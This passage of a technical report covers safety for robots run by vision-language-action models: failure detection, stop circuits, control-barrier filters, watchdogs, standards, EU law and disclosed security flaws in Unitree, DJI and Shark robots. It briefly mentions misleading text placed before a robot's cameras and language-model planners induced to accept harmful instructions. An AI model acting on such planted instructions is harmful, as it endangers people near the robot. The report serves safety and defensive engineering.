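The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, meaning that the new run is statistically interchangeable with the runs used to set the threshold. A turned camera, a slower server or a new task breaks this assumption. Gu and colleagues set their threshold on familiar tasks and apply it to unfamiliar ones, where the guaranteed false-alarm rate may not hold. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a detector that produced random scores would satisfy it while missing nearly every failure.

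The more reliable a robot is, the larger the share of a given detector's alarms that will be false. Sunday's laundry robot succeeded in 99.1% of its attempts, so 1,000 attempts would include about nine failures. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 50 false alarms in the other 991. Even if it caught all nine failures, about 85% of its alarms would be false, rather than 5%.

### How early an alarm comes

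These detectors predict whether the robot will complete its task, so an alarm can come before the run ends but still after the mistake. In two of Gu and colleagues' examples on a real arm, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper. That leaves time to retry or call a person, but not to prevent the drop. Gu and colleagues also report that SAFE can detect some failures before a human observer would judge the run a failure.

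Smoothing causes some of the delay. In Seligmann and colleagues' method, each new disagreement score is 90% of the previous score plus 10% of the latest measurement. After a sudden, lasting rise in disagreement, the score takes seven inferences to reflect half of it. At five inferences a second, that is 1.4 seconds, during which a hand moving at 0.5 m/s travels 70 cm.

Forceful contacts happen even faster. Fan and colleagues found that the force typically exceeded the limit for a single control step on LIBERO and for four steps (at most 200 ms) in the kitchen tasks, with little build-up beforehand. A detector that checks once per chunk could easily miss the contact until after the impact. Seligmann and colleagues say that a robot working around people cannot rely on their detector alone for safety.

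### False alarms per hour

A low false-alarm rate per check can still produce frequent false alarms over a whole run. At five checks a second, a detector makes 18,000 checks an hour. If 0.1% of them give a false alarm, there are 18 false alarms an hour, or one every 200 seconds on average. Sunday's robot takes 139 seconds to fold a garment, so if the checks were independent, about half of all successful folds would set off at least one false alarm.

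High scores tend to cluster, so the 18 alarms might cause fewer separate interruptions. Still, limiting false alarms to one per eight-hour day would require a rate of about one in 144,000 checks. Conformal prediction avoids this problem by setting the threshold for whole runs. With a false-alarm rate of 5% per fold and 26 folds an hour, the laundry robot would stop unnecessarily about 1.3 times an hour.

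### How little a perfect score can prove

Developers often test a robot 10 or 20 times and report that it never failed. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that still gives a perfect score at least 5% of the time comes from setting this equal to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a robot completes n trials without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Guo and Guo's arm succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% (the approximation gives 15%). Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,000. At 139 seconds each, 3,000 folds would take 116 hours, and a single failure would raise the number of trials needed. Sunday's 7 failures in 785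 attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7%.

Tens of trials can show that a robot can do a task, or that one method is far better than another, but not that a robot rarely fails. A robot that does 100 tasks a day with a 1% failure rate fails about once a day, and 20 perfect trials can't distinguish it from one that fails ten times as often. The same calculation applies to collisions and other violations, which matter even when they are too rare to appear in a short test.

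The trials also have to resemble the robot's working conditions. Twenty attempts with the same cup in the same place provide less information than 20 in different kitchens. Liu and Thapa Magar could have measured the 4.5% violation rate very precisely by running thousands of trials with the familiar view and no delay, but they would have learned nothing about the 58.5% rate under the worst combination. Retraining the model or moving it to a slower computer can also change the failure rate, so earlier trials are weak evidence of how the robot will behave after the change.

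## Stopping safely when the model is late, wrong or unreachable

A failure detector may raise its alarm only after a glass has hit the floor, and a detector that runs on a server can't help when the connection is down. Robots therefore need protective layers that don't depend on the policy. The fastest layers act within milliseconds but use hardly any information about the scene. The slowest can take account of what a situation means, but they need seconds or minutes. These response times are rough:

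| Layer | What triggers it | Response time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint and force limits | Too much speed or force, or a joint out of range | Milliseconds |
| Safety-rated stop circuit | A stop button, a person detected nearby, an exceeded limit | Tens of milliseconds, plus braking |
| Safety filter | A command that would bring the arm too close to a known object | One control step |
| Watchdog | A missing message or an outdated action | Tenths of a second |
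| Fallback controller | An alarm from a watchdog or failure detector | Up to several seconds |
| Request for help | A situation the fallback can't resolve | Seconds to minutes |

### Force limits and stop circuits

Motor controllers typically check the joints about a thousand times a second and stop the arm if the force on it exceeds a limit. This limits the damage from a contact but doesn't prevent the contact.

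A *safety-rated stop circuit* stops the robot when someone presses an emergency stop button, a sensor detects a person, or the robot exceeds a limit. It usually has two channels that monitor each other, so that a single fault stops the robot instead of disabling the circuit. For example, a broken wire to the emergency stop button stops the robot, just as pressing the button would.

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop:

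- *Category 0* cuts the power to the motors immediately, and mechanical brakes or friction stop the arm.
- *Category 1* slows the motors under control and cuts the power once the robot has stopped.
- *Category 2* slows the motors under control and leaves the power on, so the motors can hold the robot's position.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 2 suits a short interruption, such as a person stepping into the work area, provided the safety circuit keeps checking that the robot is standing still.

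A stop command that passes through the robot's AI software takes much longer. In *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025), a robot took 1.41 seconds on average to stop after someone said "Emergency Stop". A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2.3 metres in that time.

### How far away a person has to be

Some robots work without a fence and stop when a person comes too close. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, published a formula for the minimum distance in its technical specification ISO/TS 15066 and later moved this material into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2. For constant speeds, the formula is

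S = v_h·(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + B + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, v_r is the robot's speed towards the person, T_r is the time before the robot starts braking, and T_s is the time it takes to brake. B is the distance the robot moves while braking. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches past the sensor before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions.

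Safety standards commonly assume a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. Suppose an arm moves at 0.5 m/s, starts braking after 0.1 seconds, and needs another 0.3 seconds and 7.5 cm to stop. If C and Z total 20 cm, the minimum distance is 0.97 metres.

If the decision to stop came from π0 in a distant data centre over 4G, the reaction time would increase by 273 ms, by Jiang and colleagues' estimate. The person would walk another 0.44 metres in that time and the arm would move another 0.14 metres, so the minimum distance would rise to 1.54 metres. During an outage, the reaction time would have no upper limit, so no distance would be large enough. A stop that protects people therefore shouldn't depend on the policy or the network.

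### Filtering each command

A *safety filter* changes or blocks a proposed action that would break a stated physical limit. Most filters for VLAs use a *control barrier function*, h, which is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. It could be the gap between the gripper and a glass. The filter accepts only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

The gap may therefore shrink no faster than α times its current size. For a gripper moving straight towards a stationary glass at speed v, the condition becomes v ≤ α·h. Suppose α is 10 per second and the policy commands 0.5 m/s. At a gap of 10 cm the limit is 1 m/s, so the filter leaves the command unchanged. The limit falls to 0.5 m/s at 5 cm and to 0.2 m/s at 2 cm, and in theory the gripper never reaches the glass. To stay within the limit, the arm must be able to brake at 5 m/s².

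If the glass is moving towards the gripper at 5 cm/s, the gap shrinks faster and the condition becomes v + 0.05 ≤ α·h. The gripper then has to back away when the gap is below 5 mm. A filter that leaves out the speed of the glass would only stop the gripper, and the glass would run into it.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) applied such a filter to π0.5. At the start of a run, a vision-language model names the object to avoid, and a detector locates it. The software then uses depth measurements to enclose the object in an ellipsoid. Five more ellipsoids cover the robot's gripper, wrist and forearm. For each action, the software looks for the command closest to the policy's that satisfies the barrier condition for all five. This search takes about 2 ms on a laptop's ordinary processor, compared with 177 ms for one π0.5 inference on the same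 laptop.

To follow a moving object, the software tracks points on it in the camera image and shifts the ellipsoid every five control steps, or 0.25 seconds. The objects in the simulated tests moved at 5 cm/s, so they could travel 1.25 cm between updates. The barrier condition doesn't include their speed.

### How well the filters work

Agarwal's tests covered six patterns of object movement, including one in which the object stayed still. A run counted as a collision if the robot displaced the object by more than 1 mm. *AEGIS*, an earlier filter that *VLSA* (2025) introduced, protects only the gripper and doesn't track the object.

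| | π0.5 alone | With AEGIS | With Agarwal's filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision | 65.6% | 35.7% | 27.3% |
| Recorded contact between robot and object | 53.9% | 23.6% | 13.2% |
| Task completed | 62.9% | 62.6% | 61.4% |
| Task completed without a collision | 29.4% | 44.9% | 50.4% |

The advantage over AEGIS is statistically significant for collisions but not for tasks completed without a collision. A real robot arm with a bottle or box in its way touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. If the filter had no effect, a difference this large would arise only about 1% of the time. But a person moved the obstacle by hand, so the conditions can't have been identical from run to run.

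The filter still allowed a collision in more than a quarter of the simulated runs, and better perception would prevent only some of these. In the runs where the object moved 30 cm away, giving the filter the object's exact shape and motion reduced collisions from 22.4% to 18.4%. The filter doesn't cover the elbow or upper arm, and it only approximates how the forearm moves when the gripper does. If no command satisfies all five conditions, the software executes the policy's original action, so the filter has no effect when the arm has the least room, even though a stop might be possible.

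A filter can also leave the robot stuck. On tasks with stationary objects, the share of runs that ended with neither a collision nor a completed task rose from 1.5% to 21.9% with a version of Agarwal's filter without tracking. Most of these runs would otherwise have ended in collisions, so this is an improvement, but someone still has to complete the task. The policy also doesn't account for the filter's corrections until it computes its next chunk.

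Cui and colleagues filter a whole chunk at once, because they consider filtering each action separately a poor match for VLAs. On a real robot, their filter guided the gripper around a bottle and the robot completed its task. The filter runs only when a new chunk arrives, so it can't respond to a bottle that moves during the chunk. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) describes a method that applies the constraints while the policy generates its actions. The tests of this method took the obstacles' positions from the simulator, so they show how well it controls the arm but not whether it would work with real cameras.

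### Hazards without a formula

A distance formula can't cover hazards that depend on what the objects are, such as a plastic bowl on a hot stove, or objects the cameras miss. In 6 of the 624 runs in one of Agarwal's tests, the vision-language model gave a plausible but wrong name, so the filter guarded the wrong object. In such a run, the arm could knock over the object that needed guarding while still satisfying the barrier condition.

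Some groups train a filter for hazards that are hard to specify, such as spilling. In an example from *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a learned filter kept a robot from spilling a bag's contents but also stopped it from lifting the bag. The paper attributes part of the problem to training with only two labels, "safe" and "unsafe", which leaves the filter unable to tell which of two actions is riskier until the last moment.

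Language models can check for a much wider range of hazards than barrier filters can, but more slowly. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) places barrier filters in the robot's fast control loop and language-model checks in a loop that runs about once a second. A robot acting at 50 Hz executes about 50 actions between those checks.

### When the connection breaks

Suppose π0.5 runs on a server, with 50 actions per chunk and 25 executed before the next chunk takes over. The connection breaks just after a chunk has arrived:

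| Time since the images | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 0.11 s | The chunk arrives and the connection breaks |
| 0.12 s | The robot starts with action 7, as usual |
| 0.50 s | The robot sends new images, which never reach the server |
| 0.62 s | No new chunk has arrived, so the robot continues with action 32, which it would normally discard |
| 0.98 s | The robot starts action 50, the last one |
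| 1.00 s | The chunk runs out |

The robot keeps moving for 0.89 seconds after the connection breaks, or 0.39 seconds if the break comes just before the next chunk is due. An arm travelling at 25 cm/s covers 10 to 22 cm in that time. A hand that enters the scene just after the images are taken could move half a metre before the chunk runs out.

A *watchdog* shortens this period. It is a timer that triggers a stop or another fallback unless a regular signal resets it. Suppose the server sends a short message, or *heartbeat*, every 50 ms, and the watchdog trips after 150 ms without one. If the last heartbeat arrives at 0.11 seconds, the watchdog trips at 0.26 seconds, well before the robot would miss its next chunk. The watchdog has to run on the robot, because a stop command from the server would need the broken connection. If the timeout is too short, jitter on a busy Wi-Fi network would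 often stop the robot for a harmless delay.

A heartbeat shows only that the connection works, and the server could keep sending heartbeats while the model hangs. A limit on the age of actions would stop the robot in this case. In normal operation, the oldest action this robot executes is 600 ms old, so a limit of 700 ms would stop it 300 ms before the chunk ran out. The software should measure age from the moment the camera took the image. If it measured from the moment the chunk arrived, new actions computed from a frozen image would look fresh.

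### Holding, slowing down or retreating

Once the watchdog trips, a simple controller on the robot has to take over. *Holding position* is easy for an arm with a heavy base, but if the arm has already trapped someone's hand, it will keep pressing. In the candle-lighting task from the real-time chunking tests, stopping this way would leave the robot holding a burning match.

*Slowing down* along the old path avoids a sudden jerk and gives the connection time to recover. But the robot is still carrying out old actions, and moving more slowly can change the result. An arm that tips a jug more slowly, for example, pours out more water.

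*Retreating* moves the gripper away from the hazard, but the arm may hit something on the way. Retracing its recent path is safer than taking a new one, because the arm has just moved through that space without a collision. A person may still have stepped into the path since then, or the gripper may drag along an object it hasn't released.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes four steps for a robot whose filter finds no acceptable action: brake, reverse to the last position that had an acceptable action, search again with more candidates and a shorter horizon, and ask a person to take over. The paper assumes that braking is always safe, so the later steps serve mainly to get the robot moving again. It also recommends that developers report how often the robot uses each step, alongside the collision rate, because a robot could otherwise score perfectly on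 safety by stopping all the time.

### Keeping several fallback plans open

Braking is a poor response for a vehicle in traffic or a drone above a crowd. A language model could choose a better one, but by the time it does, the robot may no longer be able to carry it out. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a method called AESOP.

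AESOP first runs a fast check for anything unusual. An object detector turns the camera image into a short description, and a small language model turns the description into a list of numbers. The software compares these numbers with those from earlier, uneventful operation and raises an alarm if it finds no close enough match. The check runs almost 19 times a second on a Jetson Orin.

The alarm starts a query to a large language model, which decides whether the anomaly is dangerous and, if so, which fallback to use. Meanwhile, a planner keeps a path open to each fallback. If K is the largest number of control steps the language model may take, the planner requires

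uⁱ(t + k) = uʲ(t + k), for every step k up to K and every pair of fallbacks i and j

where u is the control command. All the paths therefore begin with the same commands and separate only after the answer is due. A drone that could land in a field or a car park has to stay within reach of both, so it usually slows down while it waits.

In simulation, Sinha and colleagues allowed 1.5 seconds for the language model's answer. In all 500 scenarios, the drone reached the fallback area the model chose. A planner that kept fallbacks available but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and one that looked for a path only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15%.

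These figures measure whether the drone could carry out the language model's choice, not whether the choice was right. In a separate test with written descriptions, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous situations and 10% of harmless ones. The time limit was also optimistic. When the researchers timed queries from their drone's computer, GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds on average and GPT-3.5 took 3.1. The simulated drone flew at 2.5 m/s, so it would travel 3.75 metres in 1.5 seconds but 47 metres in 18.9. The method's safety proof assumes that the answer arrives within K steps, and Sinha and colleagues leave open how to choose a fallback if it doesn't.

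Several of the same researchers later moved the slow steps to before the alarm. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model looks for landing places during normal flight, which takes about 6 seconds. Another model lists possible dangers, such as fire or nearby people, in 4 to 16 seconds. After an alarm, the software only has to check the places against the stored dangers (11 ms) and plan a path (1.28 seconds on average).

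Ganai and colleagues describe this response as instantaneous, but at 2.5 m/s a drone would fly another 3.2 metres before its plan was ready. The accuracy of the danger check also depends on which language model it uses. On data from a four-legged robot at a building site, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe scenes) ranged from 66% to 90% across three models. Asking a reasoning model directly gave up to 87%, so the check's main benefit on this data is speed. The method assumes that fallback places do not move, so it cannot be used to merge into a lane of moving traffic.

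### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Cutting the power makes most factory arms safe because brakes hold the joints, but a two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright and can fall if the power is cut. If a rigid robot 1.6 metres tall toppled like a pole, its head would hit the floor at √(3·9.81·1.6), or about 6.9 m/s. A real robot's joints would fold, but it could still injure anyone nearby.

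It would be safer for the robot to crouch or sit down before the power goes off, as in a category 1 stop. But the robot then depends on its balance controller, joint sensors and battery during the stop, and a failure in one of these may be the reason it is stopping. If the balance controller ran on a distant server, the stop would also depend on the network.

Existing standards leave a gap for industrial robots that have to balance. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, and the one for service robots doesn't apply to industrial sites. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. ISO says it has reached the committee draft stage. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의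 본격화* reports that Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade group, expects publication around May 2028. China has drafted its own plan for at least 100 humanoid-robot standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

During a demonstration at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid robot fell on its back and thrashed its arms and legs after its remote connection "reportedly failed", according to NDTV. Several engineers tried to hold it down and appeared unable to switch it off straight away. Adnkronos' *Robot umanoidi fuori controllo in Cina, i video dei malfunzionamenti* also links the movements to a remote control that had stopped working.

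The cause is unconfirmed. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* relies on a circulating video and unnamed reports, and RIA Novosti's *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (2026) takes its footage from the Chinese portal Cnwest. None of these reports includes a technical investigation. A lost connection alone doesn't explain why the robot kept moving, because a watchdog should have detected the loss. Once the robot was on its back, cutting the power could no longer make it fall, so an immediate category 0 stop would have been appropriate.

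ISO 25785-1 would probably not have applied even if it had been in force. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls.

### What the rules require of learned control

ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025) sets safety requirements for industrial robots. Its published scope doesn't mention learned control, so a factory arm that runs a VLA needs the same basic protection as one that runs a fixed program. The scope excludes places open to the public. The standard treats the robot as an incomplete machine, so a company that installs one also has to assess the gripper, the task and the surroundings, which ISO 10218-2 covers. ISO standards are voluntary, but customers and regulators often require them.

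The EU's Machinery Regulation is binding and applies from 20 January 2027. If a machine has self-evolving behaviour or logic and works with varying degrees of autonomy, its control system must not make it act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. If a wireless control connection fails, this must not lead to a hazardous situation. A robot that keeps executing an old action chunk after losing contact with its server would have to meet that requirement through its watchdog and fallback.

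Autonomous mobile machines also need a supervisory function that lets a person stop them remotely. This function doesn't replace the emergency stop on the machine itself, which the regulation requires with few exceptions.

An outside body must assess machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour if they perform a safety function. It is debatable whether "self-evolving" covers a policy such as π0.5, whose weights don't change after training. A manufacturer can largely avoid the question by using conventional circuits for the safety functions, so that the policy moves the arm but has no part in stopping it to protect a person.

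## Security of robots that take commands over a network

The protective layers described so far deal mainly with accidents, such as a broken connection or a bad prediction. A robot on a network also needs protection from people who want to control it or look through its cameras. A watchdog, for example, stops the robot when messages from its server stop arriving, but it does nothing if an intruder sends messages on time in the server's place.

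There are five main places where someone other than the owner could influence a robot:

| Access point | What an intruder could gain | Robots affected at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bluetooth, local Wi-Fi or the phone app | Control of movement, cameras and microphones | Those within radio range, or more if the attack spreads |
| The maker's cloud service | Camera images, sound, home maps and often remote control | Possibly the whole fleet |
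| The server that runs the model | The images sent for inference and control of the actions returned | Every robot the server controls |
| The update channel | Lasting control of the robot's software | Every robot that installs the update |
| Text or objects in front of the cameras | Influence over what the robot does with its existing skills | Those that see the text or object |

Anyone who controlled a server running π0.5 could see the robot's surroundings and move its arms anywhere the onboard limits allowed, although none of the cases below involved a model server. Researchers have also induced language-model planners on robots to accept harmful instructions.

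### Flaws in Unitree's robots

The Chinese company Unitree makes four-legged and humanoid robots. Security researchers often study them because they are affordable and easy to get, so the number of published flaws doesn't show that they are less secure than other robots.

In March 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a remote-access service that Unitree had installed on its Go1 robot dog without telling owners. Anyone with the service's access key could control the robots and watch their live camera feeds. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* reports that 1,919 robots had connected to the service, but only two were still active.

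The flaw is listed in CVE, a public catalogue that numbers known vulnerabilities. AHA!, the group that coordinated the disclosure, reports in *CVE-2025-2894* (2025) that Unitree cancelled the key within two days. AHA! still advised owners to disable the service, because a new key would restore the access. In Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), Unitree replied that hackers had obtained the key illegally, that it had shut the service down, and that newer models were unaffected.

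In September 2025, the same researchers disclosed a different flaw in those newer models, which let someone within Bluetooth range take complete control of Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports their warning that one compromised robot could automatically take over others nearby. Nobody has published a count of vulnerable robots, but AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) states that every robot of these four models with then-current *firmware* (built-in software) had the flaw.

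The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May. In July, the company told them that a fix might take years, and it stopped replying the same month. On 29 September, nine days after they went public, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. AHA! confirmed on 7 October that recent updates did not fix this flaw.

In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to take full control of a G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid. One works from Bluetooth range (INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026)) and the other from the local network (INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026)). INCIBE rates both as high severity and lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected. In *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, Paganini (2026) quotes Laflamme on the possible consequences, which include spying through the cameras and microphones, replacing the onboard AI models, and disabling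 collision detection on a robot that weighs about 40 kg. The Bluetooth attack could also spread between robots, but Laflamme tested it on only two robots in one room.

Unitree responded faster this time. In July 2026, about two months after Laflamme's report, it changed its cloud service to check that an account holder owns the robot in question. Without a firmware update, this stopped the Bluetooth attack, as Laflamme had demonstrated it, from working on robots the attacker didn't own. The firmware flaws took longer to fix. When The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) appeared on 28 August, nobody had verified a fixed version. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that this version should block the attack, though Laflamme had not checked this.

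Modern Robotics & A.I. also describes similar flaws in a more specialised machine, the Vision 60 robot dog that Ghost Robotics makes for armed forces and security teams. Someone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, steer it and trigger its emergency stop. Another flaw could let an intruder lock out the real operator. The official advisory listed no fix.

### Flaws in the cloud services of robot vacuums

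The vacuum cases involved far more machines, because each maker's cloud service connects to all of its robots. In early 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller. DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries (Lichtenberg, 2026). According to DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026), he could have seen and heard inside people's homes and generated floor plans of them.

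DJI says in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it found the flaw in the Romo in late January, before two outside researchers reported it. TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* reported that DJI had not fully fixed the flaw when the story broke. DJI later said that its updates had resolved the problem and that it had found no evidence of misuse. The Romo already held several security certifications, which had not prevented the flaw.

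A researcher known as tokay0 found a similar flaw in Shark vacuums, made by the American company SharkNinja. Someone with access to one vacuum could gain access to others in the same region of Amazon's cloud, including their live camera images, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords. According to Tom's Hardware, he counted 1,517,605 serial numbers in one region over 24 hours, and 673,816 of those devices replied to a test message. He tested the attack itself only on vacuums he had bought.

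SharkNinja acknowledged his report on 12 March 2026 but still hadn't fixed the flaw when he published his findings on 13 July. It fixed the flaw in the cloud on 20 July, so owners didn't have to install anything. The company told Vacuum Wars that it had "completely addressed" the problem. The fix came 130 days after SharkNinja acknowledged the report but only a week after publication, so the earlier delay probably had little to do with how hard the flaw was to fix.

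A security tester quoted in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) calls this a failure to distinguish authentication from authorisation. *Authentication* establishes who is making a request, and *authorisation* determines what that person or device may do. DJI's service and Unitree's cloud service had the same kind of flaw. They authenticated customers but did not restrict them to their own robots.

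### Checking commands and updates

To authenticate a command, the sender can attach a short tag computed from the message and a secret key:

t = MAC(k, m)

Here m is the command together with a running number, k is a key known only to the robot and its authorised controller, and MAC is a *message authentication code*, a standard function. The robot computes the tag itself and rejects the command if the result differs from the tag it received. The running number prevents an intruder from reusing a recorded command. A typical tag is 32 bytes, which adds only about 1% to the size of a π0.5 chunk. Each robot needs its own key, so that a key stolen from one doesn't work on the others.

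Some robots do not check who is sending them commands. For example, NVD (2026), the US government's vulnerability database, lists a flaw that let anyone on the local network send a program to a Go2 robot without logging in.

Authentication shows only that the sender has the key. An intruder who takes over the model server can send harmful commands with valid tags. Authentication also doesn't protect against a misleading sign in front of the robot, because the image comes from the robot's own camera.

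Updates need a *digital signature*. The maker signs each update with a private key, and the robot checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. Encryption alone is a poor substitute if an attacker can obtain the key. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes this problem in Unitree's update system, where a robot could accept altered firmware as genuine. The flaw appeared to affect every model on sale in February 2026, although there was no publicly documented way to install altered firmware without the owner's knowledge. The US cybersecurity agency CISA's advisory *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)* lists flaws that could have let attackers send malicious updates to seven vacuum models or series.

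The signature should also cover the policy's weights, because someone who alters them can change how the robot moves without altering the rest of the software. But anyone who steals the maker's private key can sign updates for every robot. The robot also has to refuse old versions with known flaws, since their signatures are still valid.

### Limiting what an intruder can do

Under *least privilege*, each part of a system gets only the access it needs. A model server needs to receive camera images, joint positions and the instruction, and to return target positions. It doesn't need the microphone, the home map or the Wi-Fi password, and it shouldn't be able to install software or change safety limits. Dividing a fleet into separate groups also limits how many robots a flaw can affect. Shark's flaw affected only vacuums in the same cloud region, though a single region had more than 1.5 million.

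Least privilege can't keep the camera images from the server, because the policy running there needs them. Encryption protects the images in transit, but an intruder who controls the server can still see them.

The robot should check every chunk of joint targets it receives, whoever sends it. If its joints may turn at no more than 1 radian per second, two targets 20 ms apart can differ by at most 0.02 radians, and the robot should reject any chunk with a larger jump. Together with force limits and stop circuits, this check restricts how fast an intruder can make the arm move and how hard it can push. An intruder who stays within these limits can still make the arm drop a plate or point its wrist camera at a private letter.

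These limits work only if the intruder can't change them. Laflamme's warning about collision detection applies to any safety check that runs as ordinary software on a compromised computer. A separate safety circuit that accepts no settings from the network would keep working. A stop button on the robot would still work if the intruder locked the operator out of the wireless controls.

A robot that runs its policy on board, as Gemini Robotics On-Device allows, doesn't need to accept movement commands from the internet. It may still be open to attack over a local radio. The Bluetooth flaw in Unitree robots disclosed in 2025, for example, didn't depend on the company's cloud. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, advised owners of Unitree robots to connect them only to isolated Wi-Fi networks and to switch off Bluetooth. He also said owners would have to hack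 the robots to secure them properly.

### Cloud and on-board control compared

A robot maker can fix a flaw in its cloud service for every customer at once, as SharkNinja did. It can also monitor the whole fleet for attacks. An account that requests images from thousands of homes should stand out in the server's records, whereas the owner of a single offline robot may never notice an intrusion. DJI concluded that most of the unusual activity on its system came from security researchers, which it probably could not have known without such records.

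The disadvantage is that a single breach can reach many robots. Suppose intruders have a 1% chance each year of breaking into a cloud service that controls a maker's 7,000 robots. On average, they would take over 70 robots a year, the same as if the robots had no shared service and each had a separate 1% risk. But with the cloud service, they would take over no robots in most years and all 7,000 at the same time about once a century.

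On-board robots are not fully independent either, because they often run the same software and have the same flaws. The Unitree attacks could also spread from robot to robot. Flaws can remain for a long time if the maker doesn't release an update or owners don't install it. Modern Robotics & A.I. cites a database of 255 robot-specific vulnerabilities, of which only 127, about half, had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% for AI software. The database covers all kinds of robot flaws, so these figures don't show that on-board models are harder to patch than cloud models.

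Many robots compute their movements on board but still get updates from the maker's cloud. This design avoids the risk from a model server but not the risk from a malicious update.

### Duties under EU law

Until recently, manufacturers mostly decided for themselves whether to disclose a vulnerability (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026). Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of connected products, including robots, to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA, *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet*, 2026). The duty also covers products that were already on the market.

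A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The same deadlines appear in itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

This duty would probably not have applied to most of the cases above, even if it had been in force. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the owner's permission. DJI found no evidence of misuse, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the Shark flaw. The Go1 case might have qualified, because Unitree said hackers had used the key to change data and programs on customers' machines.

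The wider duties to design products securely and fix their vulnerabilities apply from December 2027, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes. Manufacturers will then have to provide security updates for a support period, normally at least five years. A robot that runs its own model could keep working long after those updates end.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which also has a rule on failed wireless connections, will require manufacturers to design machines so that a connection to a remote device doesn't create a hazard.

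## Human supervision of robots run from a distance

A network connection lets a robot's maker put a distant person in charge, though it also gives intruders a way in. In *teleoperation*, that person drives the robot directly. In *remote assistance*, the robot drives itself and the person responds to its requests for help. A *fleet supervisor* watches many robots and can halt them, but gives no other instructions.

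California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance in *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the car in real time. A remote assistant gives the car information, advice or a new goal, or alerts it that it needs to fall back to a safe stop.

When it is unclear how a car run by the American robotaxi company Waymo should proceed, the car requests advice from a human assistant, who can signal the safest action but does not take control (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). The assistant gets live and recorded camera views and a 3D map of what the car's sensors detect, according to TechYes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*.

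The three jobs compare roughly as follows:

| Role | What the person sees | Age of the information | What the person can do in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teleoperator | Live video, speed or joint positions | Tenths of a second | Correct slow movements, if the delay stays short |
| Remote assistant | Camera views, a map and the robot's question | Tenths of a second, after a wait in the queue | Decide for a robot that can safely wait |
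| Fleet supervisor | Positions, status and alarms for many robots | Up to several seconds | Prevent further accidents, but rarely the one under way |

### How delay affects a remote driver

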